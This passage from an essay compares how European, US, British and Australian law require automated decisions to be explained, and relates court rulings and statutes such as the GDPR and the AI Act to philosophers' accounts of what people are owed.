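A systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the academic literature meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). An earlier paper, *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024), suggests one reason why this is hard. It compared several areas of European law and concluded that each requires explanations with different properties. It also found that existing methods do not fully meet the requirements, especially for faithfulness. A company therefore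 cannot expect to buy one explanation tool that satisfies every law. A summary simple enough for a refused customer may be too rough for a court deciding who is liable for an accident.

*An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic and calls rights like those in the GDPR and the AI Act reassuring but misleading. It argues that legal explanations presuppose intelligible causes and normative justification, and that most machine learning systems cannot meaningfully provide either. The point about causes is serious because the Court of Justice allows no exception for complexity, so an organization that cannot find out what its model did may be unable to use it lawfully for such decisions. The point about justification is weaker, because the people who chose the model can be asked to justify it.

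In 2022 the Court of Justice held that authorities screening airline passengers could not use self-learning systems that change their own criteria. It reasoned in part that people might be unable to find out why such a system had flagged them, and so could not effectively challenge the result in court.

### The philosophy behind the rules

The passenger ruling is close to Vredenburgh's view that institutions with the power to impose serious harm should not use procedures too opaque to explain. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling is also close to her position, because it requires a high-level description that ordinary people can follow, so that they can hold decision-makers to account. But holding them to account is only one of the three abilities she wants to protect. The ruling gives people no say in the rules, and most of what it requires comes after the decision. It would do little to help Vaassen's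 student, who needs to know years in advance what a government employer will reward.

US credit law is closer than the GDPR to the view that the duty to explain a decision depends on the stakes, not the technology. Robbins takes this view of loans, and Jongepier and Keymolen's symmetry thesis supports it. The GDPR, like Günther and Kasirzadeh, treats automated decisions as a special danger. Taylor's objection that people need to know why a factor matters applies fully to US credit notices, which can name a factor without explaining its relevance.

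Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act mainly serve the decision-maker, and correspond to what Cheon calls a professional's control over a decision. The first half of Article 86, on the role of the system, is useful even to someone who can no longer change anything, such as Carmen Arroyo, the mother who wanted to know whom to blame. Australia's rule is a weak form of the publicity that Lazar demands, because the public can find out that an organization uses a program but not what rules the program applies.

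None of these laws adopts the sceptics' view that people are owed no explanation. The British reform comes closest to Karlan and Kugelberg's position, since it relaxes the limits on automated decisions and relies heavily on human review and the chance to contest a decision. None of the laws clearly gives a refused applicant what Sarah Bax, the Washington teacher, asked for. Under the credit directive, an applicant can ask how her four years in a job affected the lender's decision, but the text does not clearly entitle her to be told why those years should affect it.
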